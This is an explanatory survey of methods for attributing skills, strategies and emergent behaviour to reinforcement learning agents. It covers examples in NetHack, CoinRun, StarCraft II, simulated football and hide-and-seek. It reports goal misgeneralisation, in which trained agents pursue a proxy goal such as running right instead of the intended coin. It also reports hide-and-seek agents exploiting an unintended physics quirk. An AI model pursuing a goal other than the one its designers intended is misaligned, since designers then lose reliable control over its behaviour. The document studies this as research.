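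Suppose an agent has four primitive actions and an observer records 24 of them. Identifying one of four actions takes 2 bits, so the full record takes 48 bits. If one run of six actions occurs three times, the observer can define it as a macro, which takes 6 × 2 = 12 bits. The record then shrinks to nine symbols, three for the macro and six for the remaining actions. With five possible symbols, each takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, so the nine take about 21. The total is about 33 bits, 15 fewer than before.

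| Uses of the macro | Symbols in the record | Bits for the record | Bits for the definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No macro | 24 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 1 | 19 | 44.1 | 12 | 56.1 |
| 2 | 14 | 32.5 | 12 | 44.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 20.9 | 12 | 32.9 |

This criterion rules out a macro that occurs only once, because it makes the description longer. It also rules out both extreme divisions, because one-step options don't shorten the description and a single macro for the whole episode takes 48 bits just to define.

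This simple code does not count the bits needed to state where the macro's definition ends or how many symbols there are, and it gives common and rare symbols codes of equal length. More seriously, it encodes only key presses. An agent that approaches one cow from below and another from the left presses "up" in one case and "right" in the other. The two cases share no key presses, so the code cannot group them, though both are cases of "go to the cow". To detect the option, a code would have to describe the key presses given what the agent could see.

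The same key presses can belong to different skills, so treating them as one skill can also be a mistake. *SkillZip* does not allow two identical-looking instructions to be merged if they apply under incompatible conditions, or a unique rule to be deleted merely because it never repeats. The second restriction matters for play as well, since an agent may use its skill for escaping a rare predator only once in a recording, too rarely for defining that skill to shorten the description of the recording.

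Jiang and colleagues use a more flexible code, in which skills respond to the state and common skills have shorter names. The code's length is the average number of skills per trajectory multiplied by the entropy of the skills, which is the average number of bits needed to name one. Their program minimises this length while requiring the skills to reproduce the recorded actions well. It does not directly count the bits needed to define the skills, and relies instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. This omission matters because, if definitions added nothing to the length, the shortest code would give every whole episode its own name. They also had to make each skill last at least three steps during training, because the program otherwise tended to get stuck on one-step skills.

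The bit counts in the table also show how a macro could help an agent learn. An agent that presses four keys at random has one chance in 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion (48 bits), of producing that 24-action sequence. If the macro is available as a fifth choice, the agent needs only nine correct choices, and the chance is about one in 2 million (21 bits). But on a task whose 24-action solution never uses the macro, the extra choice makes success about 200 times less likely.

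In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) study skills in deterministic environments where the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal. They show that skills help less when solutions are hard to compress, and that adding macros can make some environments harder to learn. They also find that skills help an agent more with discovering solutions than with learning from existing experience.

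### Environment or agent

Bottlenecks and communities are properties of the environment, so researchers can compute them from the possible transitions without observing an agent. The criterion of Solway and colleagues also takes into account a set of tasks and their best solutions. It identifies the skills that would be useful to an agent facing those tasks, but an actual agent may have other skills or none.

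Description length can describe a particular agent if researchers apply it to recordings of that agent's play rather than to ideal solutions. This makes it closer to what they need when they divide a flat policy's behaviour into segments, as a program called HiSD does with recorded play. Some of the repetition may still come from the environment, since any agent that walks down a long corridor produces a very compressible record. Comparing several agents in the same environment would help, because a pattern they all share is weak evidence about any one of them. A compact description of behaviour also does not show whether the network's internal activity has a matching unit.

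### Built-in options in NetHack

Flat agents, which have no built-in options, remain the usual choice despite the apparent usefulness of options. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which built-in options helped and investigates why. The agents played NetHack, a game no program has ever won, and earned reward for revealing new parts of the map.

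The method extends *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), in which each option has its own reward and the controller picks one option at a time. Matthews and colleagues instead let the controller mix five rewards by setting a weight on each. The rewards are for revealing the map, returning to a higher floor of the dungeon, getting better armour, eating and gaining experience. The controller also chooses how long the mixture applies, from 1 to 128 steps. A lower-level policy then selects primitive actions to maximise the mixed reward.

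Each type of agent was trained five times, for 40 billion steps. The new agent learned more slowly at first, overtook the others at about 5 billion steps and finished with the highest score. A flat agent trained only on the map reward entered a side branch called the Gnomish Mines in fewer than half of its episodes, probably because it always went down and never returned to look for an entrance it had missed. The new agent regularly visited both the Mines and the main branch.

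Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefits of hierarchy in their method "come from increased exploration rather than long term reasoning", where exploration means trying out varied behaviour during training. A common argument for hierarchy is that a controller can reason over long periods, so they tested this by varying the controller's discount factor, which made little difference. Even with a factor close to 0.99 (a horizon of about 100 steps), the new agent outperformed a flat agent with a factor of 0.9995 (about 2,000 steps). When they increased the number of rewards from two to five in another test, the new agent generally improved, while the older method, which can only pick one reward at a time, got worse.

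This claim does not mean that temporal abstraction, the use of actions that last many steps, contributed nothing. Every version of their agent could commit to a mixture for up to 128 steps, and they report no comparison with a version that had to choose again at every step. Klissarov and colleagues point out that committing to one course of action for a while may itself be a good way to explore. The lower-level policy also kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout the first test, so part of the agent still took account of rewards about 1,000 steps away. The evidence for exploration is also indirect. In the body of the paper, Matthews and colleagues write only that the improvements "could come from" it.

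The built-in options in this agent are also unlike the skills an observer would name. One option might amount to valuing food and unexplored ground for 32 steps, then stopping even in the middle of a fight. Agents in this version of NetHack also learn to press "9", "9" and "s" in succession, which makes the character wait and heal for 99 turns. That sequence is much closer to a skill in the ordinary sense, but it is not one of the controller's choices, so an observer would have to find it in the key presses.

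## Exploration and enemy avoidance as examples of strategies

Attributing an option to an agent requires specifying the option's three parts, but researchers have no equally standard definition of a strategy. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for every situation a player could face. Every policy is a strategy by that definition, even one that presses keys at random, so it can't be used to distinguish an agent that explores from one that wanders. Researchers who extract strategies from recorded play use narrower definitions.

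### Strategies as sequences of events

In *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023) define a strategy as a partial sequence of events that leads to an event of interest. In Pacman, for example, "collect a power-up, then kill a ghost" is a strategy for killing ghosts. The sequence is partial because it leaves out the moves made and dots eaten in between.

Their program picks out events that earn an unusually large reward. For each one, it collects recordings in which a trained agent reaches the event and recordings of a randomly acting agent in which the event never happens. It shortens the random recordings if they are longer, because almost every kind of event turns up sooner or later in a long recording. Each event e then receives a weight,

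$$l(e) = \max(0,\ f_{+}(e) - f_{-}(e))$$

where f₊ is the share of the trained agent's recordings that contain e, and f₋ is the share of the random agent's. If power-ups appear in 100 per cent of the first set and 20 per cent of the second, their weight is 0.8. An event that never occurs in the random recordings gets a weight of 1.

The program discards events with weights below 0.1. It then compares pairs of the trained agent's recordings with a modified Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two DNA sequences. Matching events raise an alignment's score and mismatches lower it, both in proportion to the events' weights. The highest-scoring common sequence becomes a candidate strategy.

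Vadakattu and colleagues ran the program 50 times on each of three games. In Pacman, it found the power-up strategy every time. In Dungeon Crawler, the agent needs a weapon to kill monsters and a key to unlock the door. The program found "collect key, unlock door" in only 68 per cent of runs, but always found a longer version that included collecting a sword and killing a monster. In 88 per cent of runs it also returned "collect key, kill a monster", although the key does not help kill monsters.

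Vadakattu and colleagues point out that the agent does best by both killing monsters and unlocking the door, so the two tend to occur in the same recordings. The comparison with a random agent probably adds to the problem, because an event gets a high weight if a trained agent causes it more often than a random one, whether or not it helps bring about the event of interest. Removing the keys from the dungeon would be a more direct test. If the agent still killed as many monsters, collecting keys would not be part of its strategy for killing them.

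The definition also leaves out the circumstances in which an agent uses a strategy. "Collect sword, kill a monster" doesn't specify when the agent would fight and when it would run. An agent that avoids every monster produces no event to put in the sequence. Exploration is almost as hard to represent, since its main events are moves, and the program discards moves because random agents make them too.

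### Strategies as logical formulas

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, build conditions into the definition. They describe strategies in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at different times. In this language, F(φ) means that φ holds at some point, and X(φ) means that it holds at the next step. G(φ) means that φ holds at every step, but agents are rarely that consistent, so Sequeira and colleagues added a softer version, G[0,d;r](φ), which requires φ to hold for at least a share r of the time over the next d steps. One of their two templates is

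$$F(C \text{ AND } X(G[0,d;r](A)))$$

A recording satisfies this formula if condition C holds at some point and the agent then does A for most of the next d steps. The other template describes an agent that keeps doing A until it reaches a goal.

They tested the method on combat scenarios in StarCraft II, in which the agent commands a small army and tries to destroy the enemy's command centre. A program translated each moment of play into 51 hand-picked features, such as whether the command centre had defenders. A second program grouped similar recordings into clusters and looked for formulas that held more often in a cluster than in a random agent's recordings. If a formula holds in a share p of the cluster and a share q of the random recordings, and p is at least q, its score is

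$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A formula scores about 3 if it holds throughout the cluster but in only 5 per cent of the random recordings, and 0 if it holds equally often in both.

One of the agents followed hand-written rules, so Sequeira and colleagues could check the formulas against those rules. In one cluster, this agent captured a building that supplied aircraft, then attacked the command centre with the aircraft while its ground units stood still. The formulas for that cluster included both the air attack and the idle ground units. This match is encouraging, although the researchers had chosen the features partly with the rules in mind.

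The method was harder to apply to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. This agent destroyed the command centre in 13 per cent of episodes, compared with 52 per cent for the hand-written agent and 4 per cent for the random one. In its largest cluster, 535 of 900 recordings, its units wandered around the middle of the map and seemed to be avoiding the enemy. Sequeira and colleagues concluded that the wandering was more likely indecision, because the program would have found a formula for the behaviour if it were purposeful.

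That inference is weak. The conditions included the distance to the command centre and to certain other buildings, but not to the enemy's troops, so the program could not have produced the formula "when enemy troops come close, retreat", even if the agent had followed it perfectly.

The template is also too easy to satisfy, because F requires the behaviour to occur only once per recording. An agent that retreated from one enemy and charged at the next nine would still satisfy a formula about retreating.

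### Strategies as stable ways of responding

The highest level of behaviour uses a third definition, in which a strategy is a stable way of responding to situations. An agent has this kind of strategy if its choices depend on some feature of the situation, such as an enemy's position or an unvisited room, and continue to do so when other things change.

This definition can include avoidance, but it needs a stated range, since no agent responds in the same way in every possible situation.

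### What counts as exploring

An agent explores when it chooses actions because they will show it something it has not yet observed. Several other kinds of behaviour look similar:

- **Random movement** also reaches new ground, but a random walker is just as likely to step back onto the cell it has left.
- **Search for a known item** uses information the agent already has, as when it returns to a lake it saw earlier. Looking for a cow when none has come into view is a mixed case. The agent has to explore to find one, but if food is all it is after, it should stop exploring once a cow appears.
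- **Exploration noise** comes from the training method. Besides sampling each action from the policy's probabilities, some algorithms add a bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out, as Sequeira and colleagues did. Researchers can check for its influence by making the trained agent always take its most probable action. If it still heads for unseen rooms, noise is not the explanation.

A simple way to measure exploration is to ask how evenly an agent spreads its time over the map. If p_i is the share of time it spends in room i, the occupancy entropy is

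$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With four rooms and equal time in each, H is at its maximum of 2 bits (4 × 0.25 × 2). If the agent spends 85 per cent of its time in one room and 5 per cent in each of the others, H falls to about 0.85 bits. The measure can mislead, as four invented agents show.

| Agent | Time in each room (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Presses movement keys at random for a very long time | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2 bits |
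| Walks the same circuit over and over | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2 bits |
| Looks into three rooms, finds food in the fourth and stays | 5, 5, 5, 85 | 0.85 bits |
| Loiters in the first room and occasionally strays | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 0.85 bits |

The only agent in the table that clearly explores has one of the two lowest scores. The random walker gets the highest score because, if the rooms are the same size, it will eventually spend about the same time in each. Similarly, in the StarCraft II experiments, the random agent's units covered the board more uniformly than those of the other two agents.

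A better test is whether the agent's choices depend on what it has not seen. Suppose it stands at a junction between two rooms. In half of the runs it has seen the left room, and in the other half it has seen the right room, but its current view and food level are always the same. A random walker will choose the unseen room about half the time. If an agent chooses it in, say, 150 of 200 runs, its choices depend on what it remembers.

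This result could still come from a habit of alternating between left and right. To check, researchers could let the agent see a room through a window without entering it. An agent that explores should then prefer the other room, while one that only alternates has no previous turn to reverse. Some of the rooms the agent has already seen should also contain food, because an agent that leaves an empty room may only be looking for something to eat. When such tests are impractical, researchers can look for the same dependence in ordinary play, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues did with a regression on agents' choices in ForageWorld.

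### Avoidance as a counterfactual

An agent avoids an enemy if it stays out of a place that it would have entered had the enemy been absent. A log records only what happened with the enemy present, so researchers have to create the other case. In a game they can do this almost exactly:

1. Save the game just before an enemy comes into view, together with the agent's hidden state. Mark a danger zone, such as the cells around the enemy that lie on the agent's likely route.
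2. Continue from that point twice, using the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) for both the game and the agent.
3. In one continuation, leave the agent's observations alone. In the other, paint grass over the enemy in every observation, while the enemy itself stays in the game.
4. Record whether the agent enters the danger zone within ten steps. Stop early if the enemy touches it, since damage from an invisible attacker could affect its later choices.

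Suppose researchers do this for 200 saved games and get the following results, which are invented.

| | Enters when enemy hidden | Stays out when enemy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Enters when enemy visible** | 20 | 10 |
| **Stays out when enemy visible** | 110 | 60 |

The agent enters the zone in 30 of 200 games when it can see the enemy and in 130 of 200 when it can't, a difference of 50 percentage points. An observer with only the ordinary recordings would see it stay out 170 times and might count all of these as avoidance, although in 60 of them it would have stayed out even if it couldn't see the enemy.

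In the ten games in the top right cell, the agent enters only when the enemy is visible. It may have gone to attack, or the edit may have shifted its action probabilities just enough for the same random number to select a different key. The agent from the opening episode turns after twelve steps whatever is in view, so its games would never fall in this cell or in the one with 110.

The first of three possible confounds is food. If a cow stands on the far side of the map, the agent may head there in both continuations, and the pair will count as one of the 60. This can hide real avoidance, because the enemy alone might also have made the agent turn. Researchers should therefore include games in which the food lies beyond the enemy.

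Another confound is that an enemy takes up space. An agent that treated zombies like trees would walk around them and pass the test. A third continuation, with a tree painted over the enemy, would help separate the two explanations. An agent that avoids enemies should stay farther from the zombie than from the tree.

Finally, the edited observations may be unfamiliar to the network, which could then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to enemies. Starting the edits before the enemy comes into view helps, because the agent never sees it vanish. Researchers can also paint grass over something harmless, such as a bush. If this changes the agent's route as often as hiding a zombie does, the test is measuring a reaction to the editing. They can also remove the enemy from the game itself, which keeps the observations natural but changes the game world as well as what the agent sees.

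Even a clean result shows avoidance only in the kinds of scene the researchers used. To credit the agent with a strategy, they would need to repeat the test with enemies approaching from other directions, and in places where the agent can stay safe only by waiting or turning back.

### Why familiar settings cannot settle the strategy

These tests all put the agent in specially constructed situations. The case for doing so rests on an argument that it is never enough to watch an agent in settings like those it trained in:

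1. A strategy includes what the agent would do in situations it has not yet met.
2. In familiar settings, at least two different strategies lead to the same actions.
3. Watching the agent in familiar settings yields only those actions as evidence.
4. Actions that two strategies predict equally well are not evidence for one over the other.
5. Therefore, watching the agent in familiar settings cannot establish which strategy it follows.

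The fourth premise follows from the rules of probability. If A and B are two candidate strategies and D is the recorded behaviour, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

When both strategies predict the behaviour equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the odds between them do not change. An observer may still favour A because it is simpler, but the recordings are not evidence for A over the other strategy.

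Someone who can inspect the policy as well as watch it act could reject the third premise. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes decision-tree policies, which people can read. In a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved during training, the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task of reaching the goal. Neural networks rarely provide such readable rules.

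The second premise most needs evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about goals. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training setting but call for very different behaviour elsewhere. A training process that guarantees only that the agent is capable and performs as well as possible in training may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. The proof shows that such an agent can exist, but not that real training is likely to produce one.

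### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that just runs to the right will behave the same way in every level with this layout.

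In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was designed for.

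One way to make "pursues" more precise is to compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed by this measure. The probability was about 7 per cent for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

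The success rate alone could easily have hidden the problem in CoinRun, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels, while a simple policy of moving and jumping to the right at random collected it in 55.50 per cent. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at handling monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

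The agents' behaviour when the coin is moved is strong evidence against the strategy "get the coin", but it is consistent with several others. For example, the agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The results of both tests are also consistent with "move away from the starting point", since the agents always start on the left.

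CoinRun also has a possible case of avoidance. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which the trained agent stayed on the left, away from monsters near the coin, which they attribute to the monsters. This explanation is untested, and the agent might simply have been stuck. Running the same level without the monsters would help decide between these explanations.

### How far varied tests narrow the candidates

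Researchers can respond to this argument by building unfamiliar settings in which the candidate strategies would lead to different actions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a coin-seeking agent would turn back for a missed coin in 95 per cent of levels, and an agent that runs right would do so in 5 per cent. Seeing the agent run on after missing a coin in one level would then multiply the odds in favour of "run right" by 19.

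*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a game level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and do badly at the right one. In one of the paper's games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. A level with the cheese elsewhere usually distinguishes "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner".

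Their experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, which changes both what an agent learns and what an observer can find out. No single amount of variety works for every game. With ordinary random selection of levels, the agents learned the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In a variant with the cheese on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that agents improved greatly when coins were placed randomly in just 2 per cent of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level could cope with coins anywhere.

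Rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing, an agent that fails in all of those levels loses at most α on average. Training that only gets within ε of the best possible return can therefore leave the wrong goal in place whenever α is no larger than ε.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. The strongest version worked well even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But it relied on calculating the best return exactly, and with estimated returns it did worse than random selection in a more complex game with keys and chests.

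Observers can use the same idea to design tests, by looking for scenes in which the candidate strategies disagree most. An agent may also fit none of the candidates. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze, some agents reached it in certain positions but not others. Neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes these agents.

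It would help if the results of some tests predicted the results of others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that they do. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects. There were 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. For each agent, they fitted a score s to every object so that the probability of choosing A over B was

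$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each pair in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The training did not require this consistency, so the result supports the idea that the agents have a stable way of responding that extends beyond the settings used to measure it.

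The extension is modest because the held-out tests paired objects that the agent had already met in other pairs, and did not introduce a new kind of situation, such as an enemy in the maze. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Their agents generalised more by shape than by colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time.

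## What it means to call a behaviour emergent

Nobody programmed the CoinRun agents to run past the coin or rewarded them for doing so. Researchers often call such behaviour emergent, but they use the word in at least three senses. The behaviour may be unspecified, which means nobody put it directly into the reward, the architecture or the training data. It may be abrupt, appearing suddenly during training. Or it may be higher-level in a strict sense, which means a coarse description of the system is better than a fine one for predicting or controlling what happens. A behaviour can be emergent in one sense but not in another, so each claim needs its own evidence.

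The philosopher Mark Bedau defined a further notion, weak emergence, in 1997. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but an observer can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. A common example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. An observer has no general shortcut for predicting whether a starting pattern will die out, and so has to run the game.

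Whether a behaviour is weakly emergent depends on how hard it is to derive, not on what the designers specified. Running past the coin was unspecified, but the designers could have predicted it as a likely result with a short argument, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. A designer who rewards a simulated robot for running may still have to train it to find out what gait it will use. Almost any detail of a large network's behaviour takes a simulation to derive, so calling a learned behaviour weakly emergent does little to distinguish it from others.

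### Football with three stages of training

To judge whether a behaviour is unspecified, an observer needs a full list of what the designers specified. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) gives such a list for simulated humanoids that play two-against-two football. Each player chooses new target positions for its 56 joint movements every 30 milliseconds.

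| Level | Behaviour | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Running and turning like a person | Imitation of human footballers |
| Ball skills | Dribbling, shooting, kicking to a target | Drills with their own rewards |
| Team play | Spreading out, passing, moving into space | Matches between teams |

For the lowest level, the researchers used about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings. They trained a separate policy to imitate each short clip, then combined these policies into one motor module. They then kept the module fixed, and the players learned to send it instructions instead of controlling each joint directly.

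The middle level of behaviour came from four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking the ball to a distant target. The researchers compressed the best policy for each drill into a model of how an expert would move. During the matches, training penalised players for straying too far from a mixture of these four models.

Even the last stage did not rely on competition alone, because players earned rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, as well as for goals. But they earned nothing specifically for passing or for keeping apart from a teammate. The drills had taught them how to kick a ball to a distant spot, so in the matches they learned when to do this and where their teammate would be.

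Liu and colleagues measured behaviour over about six weeks of training, or 80 billion steps. In the first 24 hours, the players became faster and kept the ball more, and after six hours they could get up from 80 per cent of falls. Teamwork got worse at first, as both players on a team crowded around the ball.

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps near the ball by one teammate only | Falling | Over 0.85 |
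| Influence of the ball compared with a teammate | 40 times as great | Less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball compared with an opponent | 700 times as great | About 10 times |
| Kicks towards the teammate's side in a test scene | Below 50% | 60% |

To measure influence, the researchers moved one object to a random place and calculated how much the player's action probabilities changed. Because this is an intervention, it shows that the players came to respond to each other, not just that they ended up in good positions. The evidence for deliberate passing is weaker. In the test scene, a player that always kicked forwards but ignored its teammate would choose the correct side about half the time, so choosing it 60 per cent of the time is a modest improvement. By the end of training, 6 per cent of touches were passes.

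Liu and colleagues attribute the teamwork to the competitive pressure to play well. They also tried rewarding players directly for kicking towards a teammate and for covering more of the pitch. Players trained with these rewards performed worse overall, which suggests that the original teamwork did not need them. However, none of the versions the study compared removed the competition, so the evidence that competition caused the teamwork is indirect.

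The team play also depended on the levels below it. Without the models from the drills, players in two of three experiments moved by rolling on the floor. In the third, they could run but fell onto the ball to hit it with their hands. "Emergent" fairly describes the division of labour between teammates, but not the whole performance.

### Hide-and-seek and its toolbox

Agents in Capture the Flag also found team tactics, but hide-and-seek has a longer sequence of strategies and counter-strategies. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each episode, the seekers could not move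 and neither team received these rewards.

| Episodes of training | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From early on | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build forts out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to jump into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the fort |
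| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the fort |

The researchers tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, during the preparation period and over the whole episode. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked more boxes during preparation. When seekers learned to use ramps, ramps moved more in the main part of the game.

These statistics support some entries in the table better than others. Box surfing produced only a slight rise in box movement, which could equally come from seekers pushing boxes out of the way. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that distance moved is ambiguous because it leaves out direction, and illustrate each strategy with snapshots from single episodes. Tracking reward would not have been enough to identify the strategies either. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes,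 probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

The agents got no reward for touching objects, so the reward did not specify tool use. However, the environment's design encouraged much of it. "Grab" and "lock" were primitive actions, only the team that locked an object could unlock it, and hiders had time to build before the game began. At least three boxes were elongated, and learning could be much slower with fewer of them. When the researchers removed the walls and used one agent per team, only two stages appeared. In two of the three versions with this result, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

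Building a fort was thus a fairly natural use of what the designers had supplied, unlike surfing, which worked because agents could push themselves along even when they were off the ground. An agent standing on a box and gripping it could therefore move the box. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with hiders locking the ramps away.

The designers were also wrong about a variant in which hiders had to protect food. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and built a small fort around them. The designers' surprise is good evidence that they had not built the behaviour in, even unintentionally through their choice of reward. But surprise cannot define emergence by itself, because it depends on how carefully the designers thought about the game beforehand.

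### When a jump comes from the measure

The hide-and-seek table gives each strategy a single date, as if it appeared all at once. The behaviour of ForageWorld's agents also shifted abruptly during training. Whether a change looks abrupt can depend on how researchers measure it, and this problem has caused a long dispute about language models.

In that dispute, the change happens as models get larger, not as one model trains. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drew attention to abilities that seemed absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has L digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the probability that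 the whole answer is right is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

If p is the chance of getting each digit right, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases accuracy on a complete ten-digit answer from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent, and raising it again to 0.9 increases accuracy to 35 per cent. The model improves steadily on each digit, but its accuracy on complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family of models. When they scored arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of by complete answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

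The general claim has a good reply, though not every example does. Wei and colleagues had already found three tasks with jumps that remained under measures giving partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that some smooth measures can also improve when a model has not got better at the task. One of these is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

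Du and colleagues also report that certain abilities appear only once a model's error in predicting text falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains when performance is scored with smooth measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise points to discontinuities that remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

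Similar calculations apply to agents. If a fort needs ten correct placements and locks, the share of complete forts can rise sharply while the agents improve steadily at each part. Measuring partly built forts would reveal the steady improvement. Researchers also need enough episodes to detect rare behaviours, since a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

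The leap in complete forts is still real, because a fort with a gap may not hide anyone. The strict measure is right for finding when forts begin to work, and the partial measure for finding whether learning itself was sudden. In the football experiments, the number of passes to well-placed teammates increased throughout training, so this part of the teamwork developed gradually, even though nobody had specified it.

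### Effective information

The strict sense of emergence compares a fine and a coarse description of the same system. Reductionists doubt that the coarse description can ever be better. *Emergence as the conversion of information* explains their view that the fine description contains all the information, so a coarse one can only be a convenient compression. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) answers with effective information, a measure of how much difference a system's present state makes to its next state.

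To calculate it, a researcher sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records where it goes next. If p_ij is the probability that state i leads to state j, and q_j is the average of these probabilities over all starting states, then

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{q_j}$$

Effective information is high when each state leads reliably to a different result. It falls if the results are random or if many states lead to the same one.

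Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it goes to A, B or C with a probability of one third each. From D, it always stays at D. For example, A, B and C could be rooms that an agent wanders between at random, and D a room that it never leaves if it starts there. Averaged over the four starting states, the probability q_j that state j comes next is 1/4 for every state.

Starting at A, B or C contributes log₂((1/3)/(1/4)), or 0.415 bits, while starting at D contributes log₂(1/(1/4)), or 2 bits. The average is

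$$EI = \tfrac{3}{4}(0.415) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Merging A, B and C into one state, "wandering", leaves a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Each q_j is 1/2, both starting states contribute log₂ 2, and the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher than the fine one, which Hoel calls causal emergence. There are fewer states to distinguish, but merging has removed all the randomness.

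Critics object to the rule that every state must be equally likely. This rule starts the system at D a quarter of the time in the fine description but half the time in the coarse one. If the system also started at D half the time in the fine description, and at A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the fine description would also score 1 bit. The apparent gain therefore comes entirely from the change in starting probabilities. In general, merging states cannot increase this kind of information if the starting probabilities stay the same.

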